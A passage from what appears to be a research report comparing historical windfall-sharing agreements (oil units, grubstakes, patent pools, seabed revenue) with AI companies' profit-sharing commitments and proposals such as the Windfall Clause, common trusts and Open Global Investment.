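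The prospectus also helps the fund by warning investors that decisions made for the public's benefit may reduce earnings, and that charities could depress the share price by selling donated stock. The employee scheme had already cost $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6 per cent of operating expenses. People who bought shares after reading this will find it hard to complain later that the company deceived them about its giving.

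Most of the published criticism concerns safety decisions, but it is relevant to the fund because the same people are in charge of both. The trust can elect a majority of the board, but it chooses only three of the seven directors freely, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. A fourth needs the approval of a committee that the founders are likely to control. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust cannot direct everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of the directors.

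The founders could also abolish the trust if all seven of them and a majority of voting shareholders agreed. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trust in a dispute over safety (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way and expects the founders to run the company indefinitely (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

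Supporters can argue that founder control protects the company's mission from ordinary shareholders, who might prefer to stop giving shares away, but this protection lasts only as long as the founders want to give. Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) that philanthropy is built into how they think the company should be run. Gadinis, despite his doubts about the trust, expects a listed company's required disclosures to be a useful check, since many more people will now be asking questions.

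### Who could demand payment

In April 2026 OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund in a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. Governments and AI companies would work out together how to finance it. The paper does not commit OpenAI to contribute any shares or money, so nobody can claim anything under it unless a government creates the fund and somebody pays into it.

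| Commitment | When | Was the company already a front-runner? | Who could demand payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit caps | 2019 | No | OpenAI's own nonprofit |
| Microsoft's AGI clause | 2019 | No | Nobody; it would have ended a partner's rights |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares and warrant | 2025 | Yes | The Foundation, as a shareholder |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | By January 2026, perhaps much earlier | Yes by 2026, no at its founding | Nobody |
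| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 2026 | Yes | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund proposal | 2026 | Yes | Nobody |

How much the founders' pledges show depends on when the founders made them. 日本時事新聞 reports that they did so when they set up the company. If so, they promised to share a fortune they had little reason to expect. If they decided only shortly before Amodei's essay, they already had a good idea of what they were giving up.

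The two commitments that OpenAI certainly made before it was a front-runner were the most ambitious, and neither is still in force. OpenAI and Anthropic made the later commitments when they could estimate the cost. By then each had reasons other than insurance to make a promise, such as satisfying the attorneys general or reassuring the public before a record share sale.

None of these commitments gives a competitor a right to money. If Anthropic ends up with most of the gains from AI, OpenAI can't claim a share, and vice versa. The commitments are gifts to the public, unlike the prospectors' split or the baseball pools, whose members promised shares to each other. They don't protect an AI company that falls behind, so they don't reduce its reason to race.

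In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that valued safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI did not promise to share money, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

Rivals can also buy shares in one another. Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting stock to seven companies when it listed (Anthropic 2026). The buyers included Google, which develops competing models, and Microsoft, which already owned part of OpenAI. Together the seven got less than 2 per cent of Anthropic, on top of anything they already held. They will profit if Anthropic wins, but they paid the full public price of $83 a share, and Anthropic got no share of their future gains in return.

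## Which designs held once winners emerged

The AI companies' commitments are mostly too new to show which designs last, but many of the older agreements have had time to succeed or fail. In the table, "holder" means whoever has the gain when it is due to be shared, or would have it if a gain arrived.

| Agreement | Unknown at signing | What the parties shared | Holder | Who could enforce it | Fate |
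|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory oil units | Where the oil lay | Oil from proven ground | Unit operator | Courts, federal regulator | Apparently honoured |
| Oil units formed after drilling | Exact value of each lease | The unit's output | Unit operator | Courts | Mostly honoured |
| Prudhoe Bay | Value of the gas | Oil and gas, in separate shares | BP and ARCO as operators | Courts, arbitrators, state agencies | Renegotiated repeatedly |
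| Red Line, joint concessions | How much oil there was | Crude oil | Jointly owned company | English courts | Broadly honoured until the war |
| Red Line, Saudi Arabia | Whether there was oil and who would get it | The right to join any concession | Jersey Standard and Socony | English courts | Evaded in 1946, renegotiated in 1948 |
| Grubstakes | Whether the prospector would find anything | The claim | Prospector | American courts | Some honoured, some evaded until a court ruled |
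| California Association | Who would find gold | All earnings | Each miner | Almost nobody | Evaded |
| Aircraft patents | Who would invent what | The right to use patents | Patent owner | Arbitrators | Broadly honoured until 1975 |
| Car patents | Who would invent what | The right to use ordinary patents | Patent owner | Arbitrators | Honoured; untested on revolutionary inventions |
| Seabed revenue | Whether mining would pay | Part of miners' income | Mining companies | The Authority, over members | Renegotiated in 1994, untested since |
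| Seabed reserved areas | Which ground would prove richest | Half of each explored area | The Authority | The Authority | Honoured so far, with no mine yet |
| Outer continental shelf | How much oil there was | Up to 7% of output | Coastal states | Other members, weakly | Untested |
| Foragers' meat | Who would make a kill | Meat | Hunter or arrow's owner | The camp | Generally honoured |
| Baseball pools | Who would reach the majors | Part of high pay | Successful player | Courts | No public test |
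| Sales of baseball pay | Whether the player would succeed | A percentage of pay | Player | Arbitrators, courts | Apparently honoured by most, evaded by some |
| OpenAI's profit caps | Whether profits would pass the caps | Profits above the caps | OpenAI | Its nonprofit, state attorneys general | Renegotiated in 2025 |
| Microsoft's AGI clause | Whether and when AGI would arrive | Rights to OpenAI's technology | OpenAI | The two companies | Renegotiated in 2025 and 2026 |
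| Anthropic founders' pledges | What the shares would be worth | 80% of founders' shares | Founders | Nobody | Untested |
| Anthropic's public fund | What the shares would be worth | 5% of the company | Anthropic's subsidiary | Nobody outside Anthropic | Shares transferred, payments untested |

Most of the agreements that were honoured never required one party to hand over a fortune. Winners who did owe part of a fortune usually resisted. Jersey Standard and Socony kept their Saudi oil, Kellogg's backers had to sue for their share of the Bunker Hill mine, and Tatis stopped paying. The prospectors whom Horace Tabor outfitted seem to be an exception.

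### Courts, and shares owned from the start

If a winner has nothing more to gain from his partners, he may share his winnings only if an outside enforcer makes him. *Cooper v. Kellogg* fits this explanation best, because the mine couldn't be moved out of Idaho and the court could award the backers a quarter of it. Foragers fit it worst, because they reliably share large animals without any court.

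CFP and Gulbenkian sued over the Red Line Agreement and settled for better terms in Iraq but no Saudi oil. When a court takes years to decide, a lawsuit mainly gives the injured party bargaining power.

The same agreement is the best evidence that owning a share from the start helps. The partners' joint company owned the oil in Iraq and Qatar, and they were still working together there after 1948. For Saudi Arabia they had only promised to let one another in, and two of them broke that promise. Since the same companies made both commitments, differences in their character or their courts can't explain the different outcomes. But Saudi Arabia's reserves were so large that their size might.

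OpenAI's profit caps fit the ownership explanation worst. The nonprofit controlled the company and had a right to all profits above the caps, yet it gave that right up. Owning a share protects a party against a partner who won't pay, but the owner can still agree to a bad exchange, especially if the same people decide for both sides.

### Repeated luck and matching shares

Foragers are the best evidence that repeated luck holds sharing agreements together, since today's successful hunter may need meat next week. Oil units are the strongest counterexample, because they last for decades even though geology decides only once which lease has the most oil. Repetition also failed to hold the Red Line partners together once the Saudi concession was worth more than anything they could expect to share later.

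The oil units are much better evidence for matching each party's share of costs to its share of gains. Smith and Libecap found matching shares in every contract that did not separate oil from gas. The Prudhoe Bay contract separated the two, and the field's owners kept fighting.

Irrigation canals in Nepal appear to work in a similar way. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contracting and the Commons* describes research by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleague Roy Gardner. Farmers near the head of a canal could take more than their share of the water. They held back because they needed the farmers downstream to help clear the canal, and each farmer received water in proportion to the labour he contributed. After the government improved the canals so that they no longer needed clearing, the upstream farmers took extra water and the canals irrigated much less land overall.

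The chapter treats this as evidence for matching costs to benefits. But the improvements also removed the upstream farmers' reason to keep their neighbours happy, which may be the simpler explanation. The California Association broke up in much the same way once its members had crossed the continent and no longer needed one another's wagons.

The matching explanation fits Hadza hunters worst, because a hunter does the work but his household gets only a small part of the meat. Matching shares probably matter most when partners have to keep making joint decisions, as the owners of an oil field do, and less when they only have to divide something that one party already has.

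### Outsiders, and the size of the gain

A small group should stay together more easily, provided no outsider can make the discovery first. The Red Line group was small, but Socal was outside it, and two of the partners joined Socal in Saudi Arabia without the others.

The carmakers' patent agreement fits this explanation worst. It had more than a hundred members, and two important manufacturers stayed out, yet the members honoured it. An oil concession shuts everybody else out, so an outsider's success can leave the partners with nothing. A licence to use a competitor's patent is useful even if other competitors don't join.

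The evidence on group size is also mixed. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, Libecap argued that each additional interest group adds claims to satisfy. Ostrom thought the effect of numbers was unclear. Some of the Spanish irrigation communities she studied had more than ten thousand users, although those users were much alike. An agreement's success can also affect group size, because a successful agreement attracts members while a failed one splits into smaller groups. The Slaughter oil field, for example, was divided because the parties failed to agree.

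The last explanation is that an agreement survives if the gain is small enough that the winner still profits from staying. The aircraft agreement fits this best, because members shared inventions but not profits, so even Douglas at its peak had little reason to leave. The California Association fits worst if only the size of the gain counts, because its members left without any known windfall, some of them for ordinary wages.

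Whether an agreement holds depends on the size of the payment compared with what the winner would lose by leaving. The California men would have lost very little. Tatis had received his advance years earlier and the company had nothing else to give him, so his only reason to pay was that an arbitrator could make him.

In most of the agreements that lasted, the winner still needed something that the others or a court could withhold, such as a legal title, a share of the meat from later hunts or access to rivals' patents.

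### What gets an agreement signed

The features that persuade people to sign are often different from those that persuade a winner to pay. People are clearly more willing to sign when they don't know who will gain, as the exploratory oil units show, but everybody knows by the time the winner has to pay. Cash in advance also persuades people to sign, but it leaves the recipient with only payments to make afterwards.

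Some features that make an agreement easier to sign also make it harder to sustain. The 1970 seabed declaration passed easily because it set no percentages, and states spent the next 24 years arguing about the terms. OpenAI's investors could accept caps on their returns in 2019 partly because making 100 times their money seemed so remote. When the caps began to matter, investors pressed to remove them.

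An agreement can also be hard to get signed and still last. The aircraft manufacturers signed only after the government threatened to take their patents, but their agreement lasted 58 years. Lockhart's forfeiture clause increased the penalty for cheating, though an honest prospector might reasonably have hesitated to sign a contract under which he could lose everything over a disputed accusation.

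### The obsolescing bargain

In the 1970s, the economist Raymond Vernon described a related problem in deals between governments and foreign companies. Before a company invests, the government needs its money and expertise, and the company can go elsewhere, so the terms tend to favour the company. Once the company has built a successful mine, it can't move it, so the government has the stronger position and demands a larger share. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

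Suppose exploration costs 20 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a deposit worth 400 after all other costs. The company needs half of the deposit to break even on average. After a discovery, the government sees the company keeping 200 after spending 20. If the government raises its share to 90 per cent, the company will stay, because 40 is better than nothing. But a company that expected this would not have explored, since a one-in-ten chance of 40 is worth only 4.

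In these deals, unlike in the prospectors' split, everyone knows from the start whose ground it is. They are still useful evidence because there are enough of them to analyse statistically. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found that nationalisations between 1960 and 2006 were more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. They add in their VoxEU summary that the pattern also appears within the same country over time, so permanent differences between countries don't fully explain it.

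Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the oil price is associated with a 0.84-percentage-point increase in the yearly chance of expropriation. That increase is small for a single year, but it can add up over the decades that an oil contract runs.

A contract that insures a government well is also tempting to break. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and a field earns 60 in a bad year and 140 in a good one. A company that pays the government 50 every year removes all the government's risk, but in a good year the government could gain 90 by seizing the field's earnings. If the company instead pays 20 in bad years and 80 in good ones, the average payment is the same and the gain from seizure falls to 60. The second contract insures the government less, but the government is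 more likely to keep it.

Yet Stroebel and van Benthem found that payments in 2,468 real contracts across 38 countries usually rose in a nearly straight line with the oil price, without a higher rate for exceptional prices. They suggest that governments reuse familiar taxes, that steep rates encourage companies to hide profits, and that a negotiator who brings up the risk of a future breach may sound distrustful. Their model also implies that even the best contract will sometimes fail, because nobody knows exactly how much a government would lose by breaking its word, and a contract that ruled out every breach would provide too little insurance.

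The best evidence on outside enforcement comes from *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026). Until the late 1960s, the United States, Britain and France sometimes used military power to protect their companies' contracts abroad, but then they sharply reduced these interventions. The paper uses data on 7,450 oil and gas fields to compare those countries' companies with others, before and after the change, in places with strong and weak institutions.

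In countries with weak institutions, the American, British and French companies began to delay production and tax payments by about three years, while other companies there did not. The delay makes sense if a company can no longer count on force, because deferring much of the income and promising the government a larger share of it gives the government a reason not to seize the field today. The governments' share of the profits rose by 20 percentage points, which more than made up for the revenue they lost through delay. When American troops arrived in some countries after the Iranian Revolution, the delays shortened and the governments' shares fell.

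This supports the idea that an enforcer matters and shows how parties can redesign an agreement when they lose that enforcer. However, the data cover only contracts that companies carried out on profitable fields, so they can't show how many projects never started.

Not every dispute fits Vernon's pattern, either. Ostrowski (2023), in *The Twilight of Resource Nationalism*, warns that people too readily attribute quarrels between governments and companies to high prices and an obsolescing bargain. The price studies do not contradict this warning, since a government may demand more because prices have risen, even if its bargaining position is no stronger.

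### When renegotiation is a repair

Gold is a current example. Its price rose from under $2,000 an ounce in 2022 to more than $5,000 by January 2026, according to NTU (2026), a university in Singapore. In March Ghana replaced its flat 5 per cent royalty with one that rises from 5 to 12 per cent with the gold price. Lünsche (2026) reports in *What resource nationalism means for Africa's miners* that governments across Africa now consider deals from a decade or two ago unfair. Investors filed 32 natural-resource cases at the World Bank's arbitration centre in the first ten months of 2025, and disputes of this kind reached a ten-year high.

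The governments have a good argument. The World Gold Council's *Record gold prices outpace rising mining costs in Q1’26* (2026) puts the average miner's margin at a record $3,076 an ounce in the first quarter, up 134 per cent in a year. At the average price of about $4,860, raising the royalty from 5 to 12 per cent would cost a miner $340 an ounce, roughly a fifth of the increase in the average margin. A typical mine would still be far more profitable than it was a year earlier. The council represents the mining industry, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate miners' margins.

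Some of the old terms were also lopsided from the start. *Affirming Economic Sovereignty*, from the German research institute SWP, notes that audits of African mining contracts sometimes led governments to renegotiate terms that had often disproportionately favoured foreign companies. And a contract may have lasted for reasons that had little to do with fairness. Paltseva and colleagues recall that British and American naval deployments curtailed Iran's oil exports when its prime minister tried to renegotiate with Anglo-Iranian. A coup backed by British and American intelligence agencies followed in 1953.

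Miners argue that they took the risk when gold was cheap and that changing the rules will drive investment elsewhere. DW's *Ghana's new gold royalty hike shakes mining industry* (2026) reports that American, British and Chinese diplomats jointly protested. It also quotes Bright Simons of IMANI Africa warning that traders could arrange sales just below the $4,500 threshold for the top rate. But Ghana's new scale lowers the royalty if gold prices fall, which makes it easier to defend as a repair than a permanent increase would be.

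Mali shows how costly a forced change can be. It raised royalties and the maximum state and local stake in mines, and Lünsche reports that it had recovered an estimated $1.2 billion from mining companies by late 2025. But a standoff with Barrick, in which the authorities arrested several people, halted a mine that produces about 40 per cent of the country's gold. National gold output fell 23 per cent in 2025 (Semafor, *Mali’s gold output fell 23% on Barrick Mining suspension*, 2026).

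The law gives limited help in distinguishing a justified revision of an agreement from a broken promise. Dickstein (1988), in *Revitalizing the International Law Governing Concession Agreements*, observed that states renegotiate concessions so often that the principle that agreements must be kept has doubtful practical importance. He suggested tempering it with a doctrine that lets a party end a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must affect an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their obligations. A rise in the gold price would probably fail this test, since parties to mining contracts know that prices change.

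A more practical test is whether the agreement is still worth keeping for the parties that lose by the change. The 1994 Agreement took away much of what developing countries had won, but it brought most of the industrial countries into the seabed system. The 1948 exit looks less like a repair, because Jersey Standard and Socony took the Saudi shares first and discussed compensation afterwards. OpenAI's change is harder to classify, because the nonprofit received something valuable for its claim but could not bargain at arm's length with a company whose directors were largely its own.

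### Cases that nobody recorded

Nineteen agreements are too few to separate six explanations, especially since several of the agreements have yet to be tested. They are also not independent, since the lawyer behind the aircraft agreement borrowed from the carmakers. And successful agreements often have several advantages at once. A typical oil unit has a court to enforce it, an operator that handles all the oil, and matching shares of costs and revenue, so we can't tell from its survival which of these mattered most.

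The cases are also biased towards agreements that became known because they involved famous discoveries, large companies or lawsuits. Companies often settle in private, so an agreement that looks honoured may have changed several times, and a seemingly broken one may have ended with a payment that satisfied everybody. The cases also exclude agreements that people discussed but never signed, which would be the best evidence of which terms are too demanding to accept.

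## What carries over to agreements about AI

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the best-developed proposal for sharing the gains from AI, suggests that AI developers sign a binding contract to donate part of any enormous profits to the public, and that they sign it while such profits still look unlikely. Much as in a baseball pool, a company promises a percentage in advance and pays only if it becomes extremely successful.

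The contract compares a company's yearly profit before tax with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues treat 1 per cent of gross world product as the rough threshold for a windfall. Their illustrative rates work like income tax bands, so each applies only to the profit inside its band.

| Yearly profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit in this band | Total owed at the top of the band, as a share of all profit |
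|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.8% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when one forecast puts gross world product at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and 20 per cent of the rest, which is $464 billion. In total it owes $488 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits would have reached the 20 per cent band.

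Because the total payment rises gradually, a company always keeps at least half of any extra profit and has no reason to hold its profit just below a threshold. The 1 per cent band also gives the company practice in paying while the sums are small. Once it has made those payments, it will find it harder to argue in court that it never intended a binding contract.

### Whether directors could lawfully sign

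Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars might look illegal. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, usually defer to directors' business judgement but expect donations to be reasonable. They use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10 per cent of taxable income, as a guide.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should look at the clause's expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the clause with stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. In hindsight that was absurd pay for a small company, but at the time the options might easily have ended up worthless.

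They also estimate that the promise would cost a company about $650 million today if it had a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards and discounted future payments at 10 per cent a year. That cost is roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

The argument depends heavily on signing early. The same method puts the cost of signing at about $576 billion for a company with a 20 per cent chance of owing those payments starting in five years, too much for any director to call an ordinary donation. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign, and they call the project urgent for that reason.

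Once signed, the clause would probably be enforceable. The organisations that distribute the money could make it an ordinary contract by promising something in return, such as setting up programmes. American courts also tend to enforce pledges to charity. Being enforceable would make the clause stronger than the pledges of Anthropic's founders, who can change their minds.

O'Keefe and colleagues take their precedents mainly from philanthropy and public finance. Google announced before its 2004 stock market listing that it would give its foundation about 1 per cent of its equity and profits, and did so the next year. Norway saves its oil income in a fund worth more than $1 trillion. American cities that subsidise a stadium sometimes claim part of the proceeds if the owner later sells the team at a large profit. In 1946 Union Minière, which had made huge profits from Congolese uranium, offered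 the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he didn't want people to notice how large the profits were.

Most of these precedents are weak evidence that a winner will keep an expensive promise. Union Minière made its offer after the profits had arrived, when it feared nationalisation, and Norway's government is saving money it already controls. The stadium contracts are the closest precedent, because the parties sign before they know whether there will be a windfall, but a sports team is worth very little compared with the profits the clause would cover. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite OpenAI's profit caps, which OpenAI has since removed.

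O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to look for ways to avoid the clause. A company could move its profits to a subsidiary, so the clause would count the profits of the whole corporate group. It could also sell its AI to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that directors should refuse any price below the AI's full value, and that the sale price would count as profit. But if the same investors own both companies, they gain from a low price, and a court would have to decide what the AI was worth.

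### A trust that owns part of every company

Developers could put shares into a common trust at the start instead of promising to pay later. Suppose three developers each contribute 10 per cent of their shares and own the trust equally. If one becomes worth 3,000 and the others become worthless, the trust's shares are worth 300, and the winner doesn't have to make a payment. Each developer has a claim to 100, so the winner ends up with 2,800 and the losers with 100 each. They could get the same result without a trust if each gave 3⅓ per cent of its shares to each of the others.

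The trust can still lose money through dilution if the winner issues new shares below market value. Suppose the winner doubles its share count, raises no money from the new shares and gives none to the trust. The trust's stake falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and its value from 300 to 150. If investors instead pay full value for the new shares, the company takes in another 3,000 and is worth 6,000, so the trust's 5 per cent is still worth 300. A winner who wanted to escape the agreement would therefore issue shares cheaply to insiders. To prevent this, the founding contract could entitle the trust to a tenth of any shares issued below market value, although companies that pay their staff in shares might resist.

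A promise to pay 10 per cent of profits has different weaknesses. Suppose the winner worth 3,000 earns 150 a year.

| What the winner does | Trust with 10 per cent of the shares | Promise of 10 per cent of profits |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as normal | Holds 300 | Brings in 15 a year |
| Doubles its share count for nothing and leaves out the trust | Holds 150 | Brings in 15 a year |
| Spends 100 of the 150 on research | Owns a tenth of whatever the research adds | Brings in 5 |
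| Refuses to pay | Keeps its shares | Brings in nothing unless a court steps in |
| Sells its AI cheaply to a company that insiders own | Loses most of the 300 unless a court steps in | Brings in very little unless a court steps in |

The trust is better protected against a winner who won't pay or who reinvests everything, while the promise is better protected against dilution. Both need a court if the winner strips the company of its assets.

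O'Keefe and colleagues considered a version of the Windfall Clause that pays in shares. They worried that investors would avoid companies that had signed, and suggested that those companies could issue new preferred shares with a stronger claim on any windfall. That would reassure new investors, but only by putting their claims ahead of the public's.

Equal contributions suit developers with equal chances of winning. If three developers have chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, they could contribute 5, 10 and 30 per cent of their shares respectively, which would make each contribution worth the same on average. But they would first have to agree on the odds, and each developer probably rates its own chances more highly than its rivals do.

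The trust also gives little insurance to investors who already own part of every contender. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes the large technology companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as hedges on their own AI work. Founders and employees, whose wealth is mostly in one company, have more to gain from pooling.

OpenAI has reportedly suggested something close to a common trust for the public's benefit. Sam Altman raised the idea in early talks with the Trump administration, according to 金融界's *426亿美元“投名状”？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. One government fund would hold 5 per cent of every leading American developer, possibly including Anthropic, Google and Meta. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed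 Government Stake in Firm* (2026) suggests that Anthropic had not done the same as OpenAI.

### Would pooling slow the race?

A trust reduces the incentive to race only in proportion to its size. In the example, putting a tenth of the shares in a trust reduces the winner's advantage over a loser from 3,000 to 2,700.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that race both because each wants the commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, against about 4 per cent if all three follow a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research. The contest for the prize accounts for more than 90 per cent of that gap if Gan removes it from the model first, and 65 per cent when averaged over both orders of removing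 the two causes. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk instead, the prize's average share falls to 44 per cent.

These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast. But if the prize matters as much as Gan's model implies, sharing nearly all of it could make development much safer, while sharing a tenth would leave most of the incentive in place.

### Antitrust limits on deals between rivals

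American officials objected that the aircraft patent pool insured companies against losing and so gave them less reason to compete. A common trust would invite the same objection. AI companies already face a lawsuit over a much looser form of cooperation. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

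The alleged agreement consists largely of an essay by Dario Amodei and same-day public replies from the heads of the other companies. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). A written contract to pool shares would be much easier to prove.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. American regulators are consulting on new guidance for competitors who work together. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants them to presume that a collaboration is safe if its members together hold less than 20 per cent of the market, or 25 per cent for joint research. A trust that included all the likely winners would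 almost certainly exceed both limits.

Paying the public instead of the developers would reduce the legal risk, because no developer would profit from a rival's success. The winner would keep 2,700 and the losers would get nothing, so the losers would no longer be insured, but the gap between winning and losing would be the same as in the developers' own trust.

Developers would be wise to get government approval before signing. Otherwise a winner could later cite antitrust law as a reason to leave the agreement, as Jersey Standard and Socony did when they wanted Saudi oil. Even approval may not last, since the American government demanded the aircraft patent pool and later sued to end it.

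### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes a different approach, in which the AI companies that might win sell shares widely, including to foreign governments and their citizens, while the host government sets safety rules. There could be one company or several. In an example with a single American company, any one foreign country might own up to 20 per cent. The version with several companies is close to what already exists, and Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo".

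Investors can protect themselves by buying shares in every contender. But unlike members of a pool, they pay a price that already reflects the companies' prospects, and people without savings can't take part directly. Bostrom replies that charities, pension funds and governments could buy shares on their behalf, and that taxes on the profits would benefit others.

Bostrom also argues that a project owned by the American government would be even less equal. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. His rough guess for world share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because it would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people. The comparison assumes that the United States would share nothing with foreigners, though it could choose to.

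Foreign shareholders would face the problem Vernon saw in mining, which is that the host government may be tempted to take an investment once it succeeds. Bostrom suggests treaties against seizure, data centres in several countries, and investors with enough political influence to defend the company. Several governments could also hold digital keys, and the data centres would shut down unless enough of those governments regularly sent a signal to continue.

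These measures protect dividends better than they protect access to the technology. If the United States restricted exports of its best AI, a foreign shareholder could become richer while its country fell behind militarily. Bostrom accepts that owning shares would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent.

### Sharing among states

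In *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a project that governments would own together. Members would invest in it, receive returns in proportion to their equity and ban the largest AI training runs outside it. Other countries in good standing would also receive equity, and the rest would lose all AI-related trade. This would give countries outside the project a reason to cooperate even if they had no chance of winning the race to AGI.

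Forethought's plan is modelled on Intelsat, an international consortium that built a satellite network and gave members votes according to how much they invested in it and used it. Under the plan, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could block a major decision but would need other members' support to pass one.

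The large American share makes the plan unequal, but it may be necessary to get the United States to join. The countries that expected to do most of the seabed mining stayed out of the 1982 treaty until the others gave up some of its terms. Bostrom points out that even a successful project can have competitors, as when the Soviet Union and its allies built their own satellite network, Intersputnik.

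States could share discoveries instead of money. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the leading country shares some of its technical knowledge and the lagging country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two countries falls within a certain range.

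### How far the analogy reaches

AI companies release new models frequently, so a company that is behind this year may lead the next. If that continues, today's leader has some reason to keep an agreement, as a successful hunter does. But AI can also speed up AI research and make a lead permanent. In Gan's full-speed scenario, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and half of the progress comes in the last three months. A company that won such a race would need little from its rivals. It is safer to plan for a single draw, because an agreement that works for one draw should also work for many, while one that depends on later draws fails if there are none.

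A state can still bind a leading AI developer. 金融界 reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign user access to its two most advanced models, and that Anthropic suspended the models until the government relented. A company with windfall profits would be harder to control. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it could bribe or threaten officials, or overwhelm its opponents in court. They suggest requiring the company to pay its opponents' legal fees and to give them access to any AI that would help it win the case.

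Making a powerful state pay is much harder. No court can easily force the United States to share its gains with foreigners, just as none can easily stop it from licensing seabed mining. Other countries would need something to withhold, such as access to data centres on their territory.

Measuring the gains is difficult but not hopeless. A company that sells advertising, software and AI can't say exactly which profits come from AI, so the Windfall Clause counts all its profits. The company could still keep its profits low by reinvesting. O'Keefe and colleagues consider market value a promising alternative because it is harder to push down without upsetting shareholders, although a company might then owe money before it had made any. Neither measure counts gains that go to chipmakers, customers or other businesses outside the agreement.

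Power is harder to divide than money. A tenth of a company's profits is worth something whoever owns the rest, but a tenth of the votes may be worth nothing if one person holds 51 per cent. The Windfall Clause would not share control, and O'Keefe and colleagues would give the recipients only non-voting shares.

Joint control usually depends on vetoes, like the digital keys in Bostrom's proposal. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that a coalition is less likely than a single country to become authoritarian, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. But vetoes also allow holdouts. Disagreements among the oil companies at Prudhoe Bay wasted oil, and similar disagreements over advanced AI might keep governments from stopping something dangerous in time.

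### Sharing money later or access now

Some people would rather spread the technology itself than the profits. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing profits as one of several meanings of "democratising AI". People who can use powerful AI from the start can earn their own living with it and don't have to rely on a winner's promise to share. A payment that arrives ten years later may come too late for a worker who lost a career or a country that lost its independence. The aircraft patent pool is a precedent for spreading the technology, since its members shared inventions rather than profits.

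Gan's model gives another reason for wide access. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and Gan notes that foreign rivals can use whatever they publish. Some AI may also be too dangerous to give to everyone.

Wide access to AI makes a later payment less important but doesn't replace it. Access can disappear as easily as a payment, as Anthropic's foreign users discovered in June. It also doesn't help everyone equally, and a person with no computer, money or useful skills may get more from a share of the profits.

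Taxation might serve the same purpose as the clause with more democratic legitimacy. O'Keefe and colleagues agree, and would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. But they worry that a national tax would mostly benefit the winner's own country, and that a company with trillions of dollars could lobby to prevent one.

### If nobody could bind the winner

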